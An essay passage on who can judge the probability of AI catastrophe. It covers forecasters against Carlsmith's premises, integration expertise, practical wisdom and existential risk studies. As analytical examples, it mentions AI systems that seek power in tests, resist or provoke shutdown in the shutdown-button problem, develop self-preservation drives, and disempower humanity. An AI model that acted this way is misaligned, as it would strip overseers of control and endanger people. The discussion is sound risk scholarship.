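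The ethical point is sound but doesn't explain much of the gap. Three of the philosophers who reviewed his report gave the last premise 80%, 90% and 98%, much closer to his figure than to the superforecasters'. But if the superforecasters adopted his 95% and kept their other medians, the product of their estimates would rise only from 0.2% to 0.5%. Scaling their direct estimate of 1% in the same way gives 2.4%, less than half of his original 5%.

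The forecasters' long-range accuracy is unproven, which is a reason to trust them less, but so is Carlsmith's. He also weakens his point about their written arguments by suggesting that good forecasters may be especially skilled at weighing considerations, a skill that is hard to put into words. A forecaster's estimate could therefore be right even if the written reasons for it look unimpressive.

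Carlsmith would have a better reason to move only a little if he had already allowed for disagreement. Suppose his estimate was 10% before he saw the results, he thought it 80% likely that the superforecasters' estimate would be lower than his, and he would have gone up to 15% if it wasn't. To be consistent, he should drop to 8.75% when theirs is lower. Carlsmith accepts that their low numbers should lower his estimate if high ones would have raised it. But he hadn't written down a forecast of their answer, so it's hard to check how much disagreement he had allowed for.

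He could also defer on only some premises. High-impact failures and disempowerment depend heavily on how institutions respond to trouble, which is closer than ethics to what superforecasters usually predict. If he averaged his original figures with theirs on those two premises and kept his own for the rest, including the 95%, his total would fall from 5.1% to 2.0%.

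## Integrating knowledge from several fields as a skill

The integrator who updated Carlsmith's figures had to check whether two people meant the same thing by "alignment" and whether one objection bore on several premises, but she didn't need to know how to train a neural network. If doing this well is a skill of its own, someone could be an expert at combining answers without being a specialist in every part of the question. Bammer and colleagues (2020) defend roughly this view in *Expertise in research integration and implementation for tackling complex problems*, arguing that teams working on problems such as illicit drug use need members whose expertise lies in combining what the others know, and that these members get little recognition for that work.

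### The work, step by step

Accounts differ on what integrators do, but most of the work on a composite question falls into six steps. A single subquestion about AI catastrophe shows them most clearly: would a leading company release an AI system after its own tests showed that the system sometimes seeks power?

The integrator starts by choosing which fields matter. Bammer and colleagues say that complex problems have no natural boundaries, so someone has to draw artificial ones. For illicit drugs, they would consult pharmacologists, epidemiologists, criminologists, lawyers and historians, along with drug users, police officers and treatment providers. For the AI company, the integrator might want someone who designs safety tests, an economist who studies competition, a liability lawyer, a historian of industrial accidents and some former employees. Her choice affects the answer. If she sees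 the problem as a race between rivals, she may never call the lawyer, and so never learn how expensive a documented warning could be in court.

She then has to find out what she can conclude from each field's evidence. The test designer can say how often the system tried to get extra access to computers, but not whether a manager would cancel a launch because of it. The historian can describe companies that sold a product despite internal warnings. However, most recorded cases probably ended in scandal, since few people investigate a company that quietly withdrew a product. Counting the recorded cases would therefore exaggerate how often companies ignore warnings.

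Terms also need translating between fields. The test designer may say a system "fails" if it misbehaves in one run out of a thousand, while the lawyer may take the word to mean that releasing the system would be negligent. An estimate that companies release 30% of the systems that fail could be about right in the test designer's sense but far too high in the lawyer's.

Some conflicts remain even when everyone uses words the same way. The economist assumes that managers know the test results and weigh them against lost sales. The historian has studied companies where bad news never reached the top, and so assumes that managers may not know the results. Each assumption is normal in its field, so neither specialist is likely to mention it, and the integrator may be the only one who notices the conflict.

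To weigh the answers, she has to work out how they fit together. Suppose the economist thinks that managers who know about the result would release the system 20% of the time, and the historian thinks there is a 75% chance that they know. If managers who don't know always release it, the overall probability of release is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1, or 40%. That is double the economist's figure, and neither specialist would have reached it alone.

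She also has to tell anyone who uses her estimate what is missing from it. Bammer and colleagues point out that researchers can't effectively study some important unknowns, such as the links between illicit drugs, organised crime and the funding of terrorism. In the AI example, she may have no records of companies' past release decisions, and the 40% leaves out the possibility that a government would step in.

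### The case for a separate expertise

Bammer and colleagues divide the integrator's expertise into "knowing-that" and "knowing-how". Knowing-that includes understanding that a change in one part of a problem will alter other parts. Knowing-how covers methods, such as building a model that a whole team can use or handling a conflict between specialists. Integrators also need what the sociologists Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, the ability to understand a field without having trained in it. People often pick up these skills on the job and can't easily describe them. Bammer and colleagues admit that they had trouble describing their own, and that many of them didn't know about each other's work until a conference in 2013.

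For more than 20 years, Bammer (2024) has been considering whether integrating knowledge from several fields should become a discipline, which she calls integration and implementation sciences. *Should we discipline interdisciplinarity* compares the proposed discipline's role to that of statistics. The comparison makes the idea plausible, because a statistician can improve a drug trial without being a doctor. But statisticians can also test a method on simulated data, where they know the right answer, to find out how often it goes wrong. Such a test is much harder to do for a method of combining a historian's judgment with an engineer's.

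*On the Nature of Cross-Disciplinary Integration* (O'Rourke, Crowley and Gonnerman, 2016) treats integration as a process that turns inputs, such as data, methods or points of view, into an output. *Thinking with Klein about Integration* (Laursen and O'Rourke, 2019) explains that the process typically makes the inputs depend on each other. The 40% is an integrated answer in this sense, because how much the economist's 20% matters depends on the historian's 75%. Keeping the economist's answer and deleting the historian's would also leave a single number, but without integrating the two.

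This model doesn't explain how to combine anything well. Crowley says, in a discussion under *Integration* (Crowley and Hubbs, 2020), a short introduction to the model, that it can help a team work out what to worry about but not what to do. An older procedure has a similar gap. In 1990 Julie Thompson Klein, a leading scholar of interdisciplinary work, published a list of 12 steps that runs from defining the problem to deciding what to do with the result. Laursen and O'Rourke observe that the step in which someone puts the pieces together is largely a "black box". For AI catastrophe, this is the step in which someone turns the specialists' answers into a probability.

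Crowley and Hubbs also ask whether people are integrating when they recognise that one alternative is better and discard the other. Suppose an integrator studies what superforecasters and alignment researchers think about disempowerment, decides that the superforecasters are right and adopts their 5% estimate. She has hardly integrated anything, but she might be more accurate than someone who carefully blends the two views, so being good at integration is different from being right.

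The evidence that some people are better integrators than others is mostly about collaboration and usefulness. Bammer and colleagues illustrate their claims with methods and past projects, including several of their own. At a 2019 conference workshop in Gothenburg, 47 participants discussed what integrators need and named qualities such as openness, patience and a tolerance for ambiguity, but people didn't have to be integrators to attend. The Aeschiried Integrators want universities to recognise integration experts and support their careers (*Towards a theory of change to institutionalise integration experts and expertise*). By their definition, such experts may lead, manage, assess or advise on the work of combining knowledge, and someone could do all of this well even if the team reached the wrong answer.

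None of this evidence compares integrators' conclusions with what turned out to be true. That matters less for drug policy, where there may be no single correct policy and a plan that both doctors and police will carry out is valuable in itself. But a probability of catastrophe is supposed to be accurate, and specialists could work together happily and still all accept an inaccurate estimate.

### Whether the skill transfers

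An integrator who did well on drug policy might still do badly on AI. For more than a century, psychologists have studied transfer, which is how people apply knowledge from one situation to another. Ballantyne bases his doubts about trespassers' skills on this research.

In a classic 1908 experiment, boys threw darts at an underwater target, which wasn't where it appeared to be because light bends as it leaves water. Boys who had learned about refraction did no better than the others at first, but they adapted better when the experimenters changed the depth. In 1941 other researchers ran a similar experiment with air guns and three groups of 30 boys. The table shows how many shots the average boy took to start hitting the target consistently.

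| What the boys read beforehand | Water 6 inches deep | Water 2 inches deep | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| An explanation of refraction | 8.5 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| The same explanation, with a sentence about depth | 7.7 | 4.6 | 3.1 |

Ballantyne cites these experiments as a case of successful transfer, but the 1941 results are less clear. The boys who read about refraction did better at both depths, yet all three groups improved by about the same number of shots. Some of the differences between groups could also be due to chance. The extra sentence, which said that deeper water moves the image further from the real object, helped slightly more than the rest of the explanation. A general principle may therefore be most useful when someone explains how it applies to the case at hand, and for AI catastrophe that person would often have to be a specialist.

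The boys were also moving between very similar tasks, which psychologists call near transfer. Moving from drug policy to AI would be much further. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, classify transfer along nine dimensions, including how much the subject, the setting and the purpose change. They think it is a mistake to look for one overall measure of far transfer. Researchers have found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but they haven't tested the conditions that matter for many key questions.

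*Cognitive Training* is more discouraging. It pools 14 meta-analyses, with 21,968 participants, of programmes that trained people in things like chess, music, video games and working memory. People improved at tasks similar to the training, but the effect on dissimilar tasks was negligible, and it vanished after the researchers allowed for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results. These programmes didn't teach anyone to combine evidence from different fields, so the results are only indirect evidence against integrators.

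Another of Ballantyne's examples is closer to what integrators do. In 1991 the psychologist Samuel Wineburg gave historians and high-school students conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, in the American Revolution. The historians examined each witness's perspective and intentions, while the students relied on their own experience. Historians who specialised in other subjects did better than the students but worse than the specialists in American history, so their method transferred but didn't replace knowledge of the period. An integrator's habit of asking what each specialist has assumed might transfer between fields in the same way.

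People can also apply a skill they already have to a problem it doesn't fit. Researchers told middle-school students that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number. One who answered 36 said the problem was easy because "I only had to add." An integrator who is used to splitting questions into premises could make the same kind of mistake by multiplying specialists' probabilities without checking what each had assumed.

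Ballantyne expects people not to notice when their skills fail to transfer. He bases this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject also lack the knowledge they would need to see that. The inference is reasonable, but the effect is about judging one's competence in general, and he cites no studies of how well people judge their own transfer. *Experts' and Novices' Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines* offers some evidence against his expectation. Experts in history, physics, medicine and psychology estimated their knowledge outside their own discipline at 8.3% on average, and novices estimated theirs at 9.2%, which wasn't a significant difference. Expertise in one subject didn't seem to make people claim more knowledge of others. But people could admit to knowing little about a subject and still overrate how well their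 skills would work there.

### How much an integrator has to know

General advice about thinking doesn't help much without some knowledge of the subject. As Ballantyne points out, people can't easily consider both sides of an issue if they don't know enough to see what the other side would say. Suppose a company reports that its AI system sought power in 12% of test runs. The integrator doesn't need to know how to run the test, but she should know to ask whether the testers told the system to pursue its goal by any means, and whether the system could have recognised that it was being tested.

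At a minimum, an integrator should probably be able to explain a specialist's conclusion in each field in terms the specialist accepts, give the strongest objection from within that field, and say what evidence would change the answer. Knowing the strongest objection makes her less likely to be misled by an adviser with unusual views. One participant at the Gothenburg workshop said that integrators fail if they know nothing about the topic, but that those who are too close to it aren't open enough. Another thought an integrator should have done research in at least one field, to know what contributing to a debate is like.

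Carlsmith's six premises involve about a dozen specialties, so one person could need years to reach even this minimum in every field. Reaching it would not guarantee a good answer either. The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration understood each other's main arguments and still disagreed enormously.

### Telling a good synthesis from a fluent one

A good writer can move so smoothly from engineering to politics that a reader who knows neither can't tell where the argument is weak. Readers then tend to rely on other signs, such as the writer's reputation or conflicts of interest. Levy argues that these signs don't justify an outsider's choice between experts. For example, an outsider might distrust one expert because of that expert's financial interests, but lack the expertise to judge whether a rival's interests are less likely to bias them.

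Outsiders can, however, ask how the answer would change if one of the specialists changed their mind. In the example of the AI company, if the historian lowered their estimate of the chance that managers know about the test result from 75% to 50%, the probability of release would rise from 40% to 60%. An integrator who cites a historian but can't say how the historian's view affects the answer has probably included the citation for show.

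Specialists can check the parts that draw on their own fields. This catches misunderstandings, but it can miss mistakes in how the parts fit together. For example, an economist and a historian might each approve their own section of a report whose final estimate of 20% is wrong because the sections were combined incorrectly.

Researchers could test for such mistakes directly. Murray and colleagues secretly changed three probabilities in a model of cyberattacks, which let them learn about their reviewer without waiting for an attack. Researchers could similarly plant a contradiction between two specialists' assumptions and see which integrators find it. They could also give several integrators the same specialists' reports and compare the totals. If one integrator arrived at 2% and another at 40%, the difference would have to come from the integrators. Agreement would be weaker evidence of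 skill, because people with the same training can make the same mistake.

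## Practical wisdom and all-things-considered judgment

An integrator who passed tests like these would still only produce a probability, and someone would have to decide what to do about it. Philosophers have long thought that some people are unusually good at such decisions because they can take everything relevant into account and see what to do in a particular situation. They call this ability practical wisdom. Since AI catastrophe involves many kinds of considerations, a practically wise person might seem better placed to judge it than any specialist.

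### Aristotle's account

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* distinguishes practical wisdom from scientific knowledge and craft. Scientific knowledge is about things that couldn't be otherwise, such as the sum of a triangle's angles, and people who have it can prove what they know. Craft is about making things, so a builder succeeds if the house is good. Practical wisdom is about how to act, and it aims at a good life in general instead of something narrower like health or strength. One of Aristotle's examples is the Athenian statesman Pericles, who could see what was good for himself and for people generally.

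Practical wisdom requires knowledge of particular cases as well as general rules. Someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest, but not which meats are light, won't make anyone healthier, while someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome probably will. People learn about particular cases through experience, which is why Aristotle thinks the young can be excellent mathematicians but not practically wise. This is a problem for judging the probability of AI catastrophe, because nobody has experienced one.

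Aristotle thinks practical wisdom also requires good character, unlike cleverness, which is the ability to find an effective way to reach any goal, including a bad one. Forecasting doesn't seem to require good character, since a selfish investor could be excellent at predicting AI progress.

Aristotle adds that people deliberate only about things they can do. A government can deliberate about whether to let a company release an AI system, but it can only try to find out whether the system already seeks power.

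### The argument that wisdom is a skill

Swartwood (2013) argues in *Wisdom as an Expert Skill* that practical wisdom is the same kind of achievement as expertise in firefighting or military tactics, drawing on research into how experts make decisions under pressure. Kahneman and Klein describe an early study in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, which found that fire commanders usually thought of only one option, not the two that Klein and his colleagues had expected them to choose between. The commanders imagined carrying it out, and if they saw a problem, they changed the plan or moved on to the next most plausible one. More than a decade of real and imagined fires had taught them to recognise patterns, such as the signs that a house is about to collapse.

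From this and other research on experts, Swartwood identifies five abilities:

- **Intuition:** seeing quickly what to do.
- **Deliberation:** working out what to do when intuition gives no answer or a doubtful one.
- **Metacognition:** knowing when to rely on intuition and when to deliberate.
- **Self-regulation:** managing fear, tiredness and temptation well enough to carry out the decision.
- **Self-cultivation:** choosing practice that will improve the other abilities.

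He then argues from three premises. First, wisdom is an understanding of how to conduct oneself, all things considered, when choices are complex and hard to carry out. Second, real people who have that understanding very probably have it through the five abilities. Third, expert decision-making skill consists of the same five abilities. He concludes that wisdom is an expert decision-making skill.

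The premise about real people is the least secure. Swartwood supports it by pointing out that researchers have found similar abilities in many areas, and that people need these abilities because they can't consciously work through every relevant factor in time. But intuition may work well in firefighting partly because a commander soon finds out whether the house collapsed, and in much of life people don't get such quick feedback.

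Others who compare virtue or wisdom to a skill disagree about how much an expert must be able to explain. The philosopher Julia Annas thinks a virtuous person understands the general principles behind their decisions. Matt Stichter, in *Ethical Expertise* (2007), objects that experts often rely on intuition and can't say why they acted as they did. Swartwood thinks wise people need both intuition and reflection. Tsai, in *Wisdom*, similarly combines a practical skill of living with the skill of explaining it. If Douglas is right that experts should explain judgments that outsiders can't easily check, the skill of explaining is especially important for judgments about AI catastrophe.

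### Learning without feedback

Klein spent much of his career studying successful intuition and Kahneman much of his on its failures, but they agreed on when to trust it. The environment has to be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and people need enough opportunity to learn them. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions, and some can detect a dangerous infection before blood tests do. Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet the first condition. Kahneman and Klein illustrate this by asking readers to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, since the century would surely have been very different in ways nobody can specify.

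An unprecedented event also gives people no opportunity to learn. Even expert firefighters may lack the right intuitions in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding. Recognising that a situation is new is part of expertise, but it doesn't enable the expert to predict what will happen next.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it expected its rivals to rush, hurried its own product out, and then took their hurried response as proof it had been right.

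These conditions are about intuition, and wise people also deliberate, but the philosopher Daniel Jacobson thinks the lack of feedback makes wisdom as a whole an implausible human skill. A chess player knows when she has lost. Someone who takes a job abroad instead of caring for a parent learns whether they regret it and whether other people approve, but regret and approval both depend heavily on upbringing and culture.

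Swartwood (2013), in *Cultivating Practical Wisdom*, replies that people can also get feedback on how they reach their decisions. Someone who discovers that they believed something only because their friends expected them to, or because of how a question was worded, has a reason to reconsider what they decided. He doesn't claim that this feedback is enough on its own. Swartwood's *Practice for Wisdom* summarises a different reply from Tsai, who argues that some people become experts even where feedback is poor, and that the goal of living well can be divided into smaller goals that are easier to check.

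Both replies help a little with estimating the probability of AI catastrophe. Carlsmith knows that he mostly talks to worried people, which is feedback on how he reached his estimate, but he can't work out from this how far to lower it. Dividing up the question gives people practice only on the parts they can check, such as next year's AI capabilities.

### Measuring wisdom

Even if wise people exist, others still have to identify them. Swartwood points out that people can seem like experts without being any better than others, as has happened in stock trading and psychotherapy. He also says it is difficult to learn wisdom from the wise, because a learner who can't yet judge decisions well may choose the wrong teacher. A government looking for a wise adviser on AI would have the same problem.

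Psychologists have tried to measure wisdom. Paul Baltes and Ursula Staudinger, who developed an approach known as the Berlin wisdom paradigm, defined it as "expertise in the fundamental pragmatics of life". In the Berlin studies, people thought aloud about a difficult situation, such as that of a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away, and trained raters scored their answers. Tsai lists the five criteria, which in plain words are:

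- knowing a lot about life;
- knowing how to deal with its problems;
- seeing how people's circumstances and stage of life matter;
- recognising that people have different values;
- recognising and handling uncertainty.

Someone who only said that 15 is too young would score poorly. To score better, they might also ask whether the girl was seriously ill or lived somewhere with different customs.

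Aristotle's view that wisdom takes years of experience suggests that older people should do better on tests of wisdom. But *Notes on Wisdom*, a post on an online forum, says psychologists' tests don't show the expected link with age. Either experience alone doesn't make people wise, or the tests miss some of the wisdom people gain from it.

How wisely people reason also depends on the situation. In experiments published in 2014, the psychologists Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross asked people in long-term relationships to imagine that either their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful. People reasoned more wisely about the friend's problem, for example by recognising the limits of their knowledge and considering other points of view. The difference disappeared when they thought about their own problem as an outsider might. If this carries over to AI, the head of an AI company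 might judge a rival's decision to release a risky system more wisely than their own.

A more recent model by Grossmann and colleagues includes humility and considering different perspectives, but Swartwood doubts that these are enough to tell people what to do. Doctors need these habits too, but medical schools still have to teach them how to diagnose illnesses. Someone could listen carefully to both a sceptic and a pessimist about AI and still have no idea which was closer to the truth. The Berlin raters scored people's reasoning, not whether their advice turned out well, so a high score is little evidence that someone forecasts accurately.

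### Probability, value and choice

Practical wisdom helps to different extents with estimating how likely an AI catastrophe is, judging how bad it would be, and deciding what to do about it.

Practical wisdom helps least with estimating the probability of AI catastrophe, which is a matter of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) describes a dispute among philosophers about whether wisdom includes factual knowledge beyond knowing how to live. Dennis Whitcomb thinks that if two people understand living well equally, the one who knows more about a valuable academic subject is wiser. Shane Ryan replies that knowing a bit more chemistry doesn't make anyone wiser, and that people in the distant past may have been wise while knowing almost no modern science. Even if Whitcomb is right, a wise person could have spent their life studying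 history and know nothing about how AI systems learn.

Wisdom can still protect someone from certain mistakes in estimating the probability of AI catastrophe. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates questions craftsmen who understand their crafts but also claim to know about things far outside them. A wise listener might likewise notice when an engineer makes claims about politics that go beyond the engineer's expertise, though noticing this wouldn't give the listener a better estimate.

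The case for relying on wisdom is stronger when judging how bad an outcome would be. Stichter, in *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue* (2016), argues that, unlike other skills, virtue requires wisdom about how different practices fit into a good life. Firefighters, for example, don't need to ask whether saving lives is worthwhile. Swartwood answers that some skills do involve choosing goals, since good teachers have to decide whether they are preparing students for exams or developing their character. On either view, a wise person has to think about which goals are worth having.

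Swartwood also describes a way to test such judgments. When monkeys threatened the fruit trees at Gandhi's ashram, some of his critics thought that nonviolence ruled out killing them. Gandhi replied that a ban on all killing would also forbid disinfectant, and he looked for a principle that gave better answers in clear cases. Someone who thinks human extinction would be bad only because of the suffering involved could ask whether it would be fine if everyone died painlessly in their sleep. If they think it wouldn't be, they must care about something else too, such as the loss of future lives. But Gandhi couldn't decide what to do about the monkeys from his principle alone. He also needed to know whether harmless ways of stopping them would work, and judgments about AI depend on facts in the same way.

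The catastrophe premise in Carlsmith's argument raises a harder problem, because it partly depends on how good a world run by machines would be. Aristotle says that what is good differs between humans and fish, and that practical wisdom is about the good of one's own kind. A person who has learned over a lifetime what makes humans happy may have little insight into what would be good for a machine, or whether anything could be good for it.

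Practical wisdom is most useful for choosing what to do. Suppose a minister is considering whether to delay the release of a powerful AI system by a year for more testing. Her advisers agree that the delay would cut the probability of human extinction by a tenth, but some think it would fall from 10% to 9% and others from 1% to 0.9%. If she judges extinction to be 10,000 times as bad as the delay, the expected benefit of delaying is 100 times the harm on the higher estimate and 10 times on the lower one. On this simple calculation, she should delay either way, so she doesn't need to know which advisers are right.

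If she thinks extinction is only 500 times as bad as the delay, the expected benefit is five times the cost on the higher estimate but half the cost on the lower one. Her choice then depends on whether the original probability is above 2%, so she has to go back to the forecasters.

The calculation also leaves out that patients might die waiting for a medicine the system would have helped to discover, that a foreign rival might use the year to get ahead, and that a delay might be easier to reverse than a release. Weighing such different considerations is the kind of judgment that Aristotle and Swartwood have in mind. An experienced minister has probably often had to decide whether to wait for more evidence, perhaps about medicines or power stations, and has seen how some of those decisions turned out. But the risks were smaller and mistakes were easier to correct, so her experience may not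 transfer well to a danger that could kill everyone.

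## Existential risk studies as a discipline for the whole question

Existential risk studies is a small field that asks what could cause human extinction or some other permanent disaster, how bad it would be and how people could prevent it. Its members include philosophers, computer scientists, ecologists and lawyers, and AI is one of their main subjects. The field has a better claim than any single profession to be studying the whole question.

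### How the field formed

In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World*, about the ways humanity might die out. Scientists and novelists had worried about extinction long before, but they usually focused on one cause, such as nuclear war. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) date the unified field to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom considered many possible causes together and included disasters that would leave people alive but permanently ruin their prospects.

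Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012. The effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, brought in funding and recruits. Oxford's institute closed in 2024. In 2025, two researchers at Cambridge's centre, Sundaram and Mani, reviewed the field in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*.

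In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) counted about 10 publications mentioning global catastrophic risks in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023. The field has a textbook, *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), but no journal that covers all of it, so general theory appears in *Futures* and work on AI in *AI & Society*. Jehn and colleagues recommend new conferences and perhaps new journals to bring the research together.

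*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023), a chapter of the textbook, describes how ideas about AI catastrophe became an academic subject. Until about 2000 they were mostly speculation. Researchers then began to model AI systems as agents that maximise expected value, which let them state problems precisely. One such problem concerns a shutdown button. A system that gets too little value from being shut down will resist, while one that gets too much will try to make people press the button. A system designed to be indifferent to shutdown has a reason to take large risks and then force a shutdown unless the result is one of the best.

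This was progress, but mostly in understanding how difficult alignment is. The result about shutdown buttons, for example, doesn't help anyone estimate how often the people in charge would press the button in time.

### What its members know

People in the field know that an existential catastrophe needn't involve extinction, but outside specialists may not. Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out in *Democratising Risk* that a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major new technology would count as one under Bostrom's definition. Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked at Bostrom's institute, put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. Cremer and Kemp say the media have repeatedly mistaken this for the chance of extinction.

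The field also studies how dangers combine. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but if a war or a solar storm stopped the spraying for years, the warming it had prevented would arrive very quickly. Someone who studied only the climate might overlook this and think the spraying fairly safe. AI could also make other dangers worse. Jehn and colleagues cite an argument that today's AI systems, which pose no existential risk themselves, may increase political tension and so make nuclear war more likely. None of Carlsmith's six premises covers this way that AI could contribute to a catastrophe.

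A Cambridge group that included the philosopher of science Shahar Avin proposed a framework that describes any global catastrophe by which critical system fails, how the damage spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or contain it. If an AI system attacked electricity supplies, an engineer could say what would break. But the spread of the damage would depend on how many countries used the same software, and containing it would depend partly on their governments. The framework helps an integrator decide whom to consult, but she would still need engineers and political scientists to supply the answers.

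Researchers in the field also compare risks, but how much they write about a risk isn't a measure of its probability. According to Beard and Torres, many effective altruists chose to focus on AI because few people were working on it and more work seemed likely to help, not necessarily because they thought it was the most likely cause of a global catastrophe.

Because extinction has no precedent, some of the field's methods are unusual. Leslie defended the doomsday argument, which treats each person as a random sample of everyone who will ever live. Suppose 100 billion people have been born so far, and the eventual total will be either 200 billion or 100 trillion. The chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 2 if the total is small and 1 in 1,000 if it is large. Being born this early is therefore 500 times as likely if humanity ends soon. By this reasoning, someone who started out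 99% confident in the larger total should become about 83% confident in the smaller one.

Beard and Torres say this kind of argument is widely accepted inside the field but generally doubted outside it. Even if it works, it can't show whether the cause would be AI, an asteroid or falling birth rates, so it can't replace estimates of Carlsmith's premises.

### Three waves and no common test

Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three overlapping waves, which differ in values and methods. The last column of the table shows how each wave's approach applies to AI.

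| Wave | Main aim | Usual method | A typical question about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, from 2002 | A technologically advanced future with as much well-being as possible | Trace each danger from its cause to the catastrophe | How could a superintelligence destroy that future? |
| Second, after 2009 | Doing the most good, including for future people | Estimate probabilities and multiply them by what is at stake | How likely is a catastrophe, and how much would safety research help? |
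| Third, from the mid-2010s | Avoiding global disasters, without one agreed theory of ethics | Study society's weak points and how failures spread | How would AI interact with war, disease and weak institutions? |

They see the waves as complementary, and many researchers have moved between them. But a second-wave researcher might accept a probability that a third-wave researcher would reject for treating AI in isolation. Even third-wave researchers don't always recognise how many subjects AI involves. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher, contrasts risks that clearly belong to particular disciplines, such as asteroid strikes and AI, with messier ones such as soil erosion. Carlsmith's premises suggest that AI is one of the messier risks.

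People in the field recognise that they lack a shared method. *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022) asks how scholars can choose which risks to prioritise and how the field can pursue a coherent scientific approach, but offers no definitive answers. The astronomer Martin Rees, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, once gave civilisation about a 50% chance of surviving the next 100 years. Beard and Torres consider the figure "of little scientific or academic value", though they accept that it drew attention to the subject.

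*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* compares ways of estimating these risks and is similarly critical, concluding that researchers often rely on flawed estimates when better methods exist. Such criticism is healthy, but it hasn't produced a standard for judging whether Ord's estimate of one in six should have been one in sixty.

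### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

The best-known criticism of the field came from inside it. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Oxford institute and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre when they wrote *Democratising Risk*. They call the field's dominant view the "techno-utopian approach". It combines the hope that technology will let people become more than human, the belief that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, and a very high priority for the far future. They think few people hold all three views. If a definition of catastrophe depends on these views, any probability based on that definition also depends on them.

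They propose studying how likely extinction is separately from how bad it would be. A similar separation would help with Carlsmith's argument. If he stopped before the catastrophe premise, which is partly ethical, his total would rise only from 5.1% to 5.4%, but the product of the superforecasters' medians would rise from 0.21% to 0.52%. Readers could then see how much of the gap between the two estimates came from that premise.

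Cremer and Kemp also object to how the field ranks dangers. They think AI often ranks above climate change because researchers can tell a more complete story about how it might kill everyone, and nobody can yet rule that story out. There is much more data on climate change, which limits speculation. A lack of evidence may therefore raise researchers' estimate of a risk, when it should make them less certain of the estimate.

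They also complain that many researchers assume nobody can stop a powerful technology. The United States used weather modification in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies, but a treaty in the 1970s seems to have curtailed further research. An integrator who had never considered such cases might assign too high a probability to Carlsmith's incentives premise. This case should lower that probability only a little, though, because companies expect to make far more money from AI than anyone could from military weather modification.

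Jehn and colleagues found that about 75% of the field's authors were men and that authors in the United States and Britain contributed around 60% of its publications. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million in grants for potential risks from AI, though not all of it was for existential risk, and technology billionaires had funded several institutes. Beard and Torres suggest that some researchers may have kept criticisms to themselves for fear of losing resources. However, Open Philanthropy asked Thorstad to review Carlsmith's report, and Thorstad's near-zero estimate is public, which is some evidence that funders tolerate disagreement, at least from reviewers they have invited.

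Some colleagues shared these concerns. Researchers who attended a workshop in May 2023 issued the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, in which they support a wider range of methods and perspectives and admit that the field doesn't have it yet. A defender could reply that almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, whatever they think of utopia. Cremer and Kemp largely accept this, but they expect much less agreement about what counts as losing humanity's "potential".

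The third wave is also a partial reply, since its members already reject much of what Cremer and Kemp criticise. Cremer and Kemp answer that such alternatives have had little influence. In May 2021, two of Bostrom's main papers had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 alternative by Hin-Yan Liu and two colleagues had 24. The comparison is a little unfair, because Bostrom's papers had been out for much longer.

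The criticism doesn't show that the field's estimates of AI catastrophe are too high. Someone who dreams of a posthuman future can still be right about how hard alignment is. A more serious worry is that people with similar backgrounds and beliefs may share the same mistakes.

### Who joins the field and who stays away

People who think AI might kill everyone have a reason to study it. Suppose 1,000 people read the arguments, and 100 of them conclude that the probability of catastrophe is 20% while the other 900 put it at 1%. If 30% of the worried readers and 1% of the others join the field, it will have 30 worried members and 9 others, with an average estimate of about 16%. The average for all 1,000 readers is 2.9%. The field's average is more than five times as high solely because of who chose to join.

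The worried readers may still be right, since they may have understood the arguments better. Many people outside the discipline may have low estimates because they have never studied the arguments. Field's survey offers some evidence about this.

The answers clustered around two views. One is that AI is a controllable tool, that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The other is that AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Respondents who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than people) were less likely to hold the first view. Of these respondents, 15% agreed that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

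However, the respondents didn't divide neatly into two camps. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

The measured link between unfamiliarity and low concern is modest, although Field describes it as strong. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", yet 51% expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, one of the predictions of the thesis.

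The survey also tested whether reading would change people's minds. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random: three warnings about AI or other technologies, and an ordinary news article about AI. Their views barely changed, whichever text they read. A few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for studying a subject, but the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project debated it for weeks and hardly changed their minds either, so unfamiliarity can't explain all the doubt.

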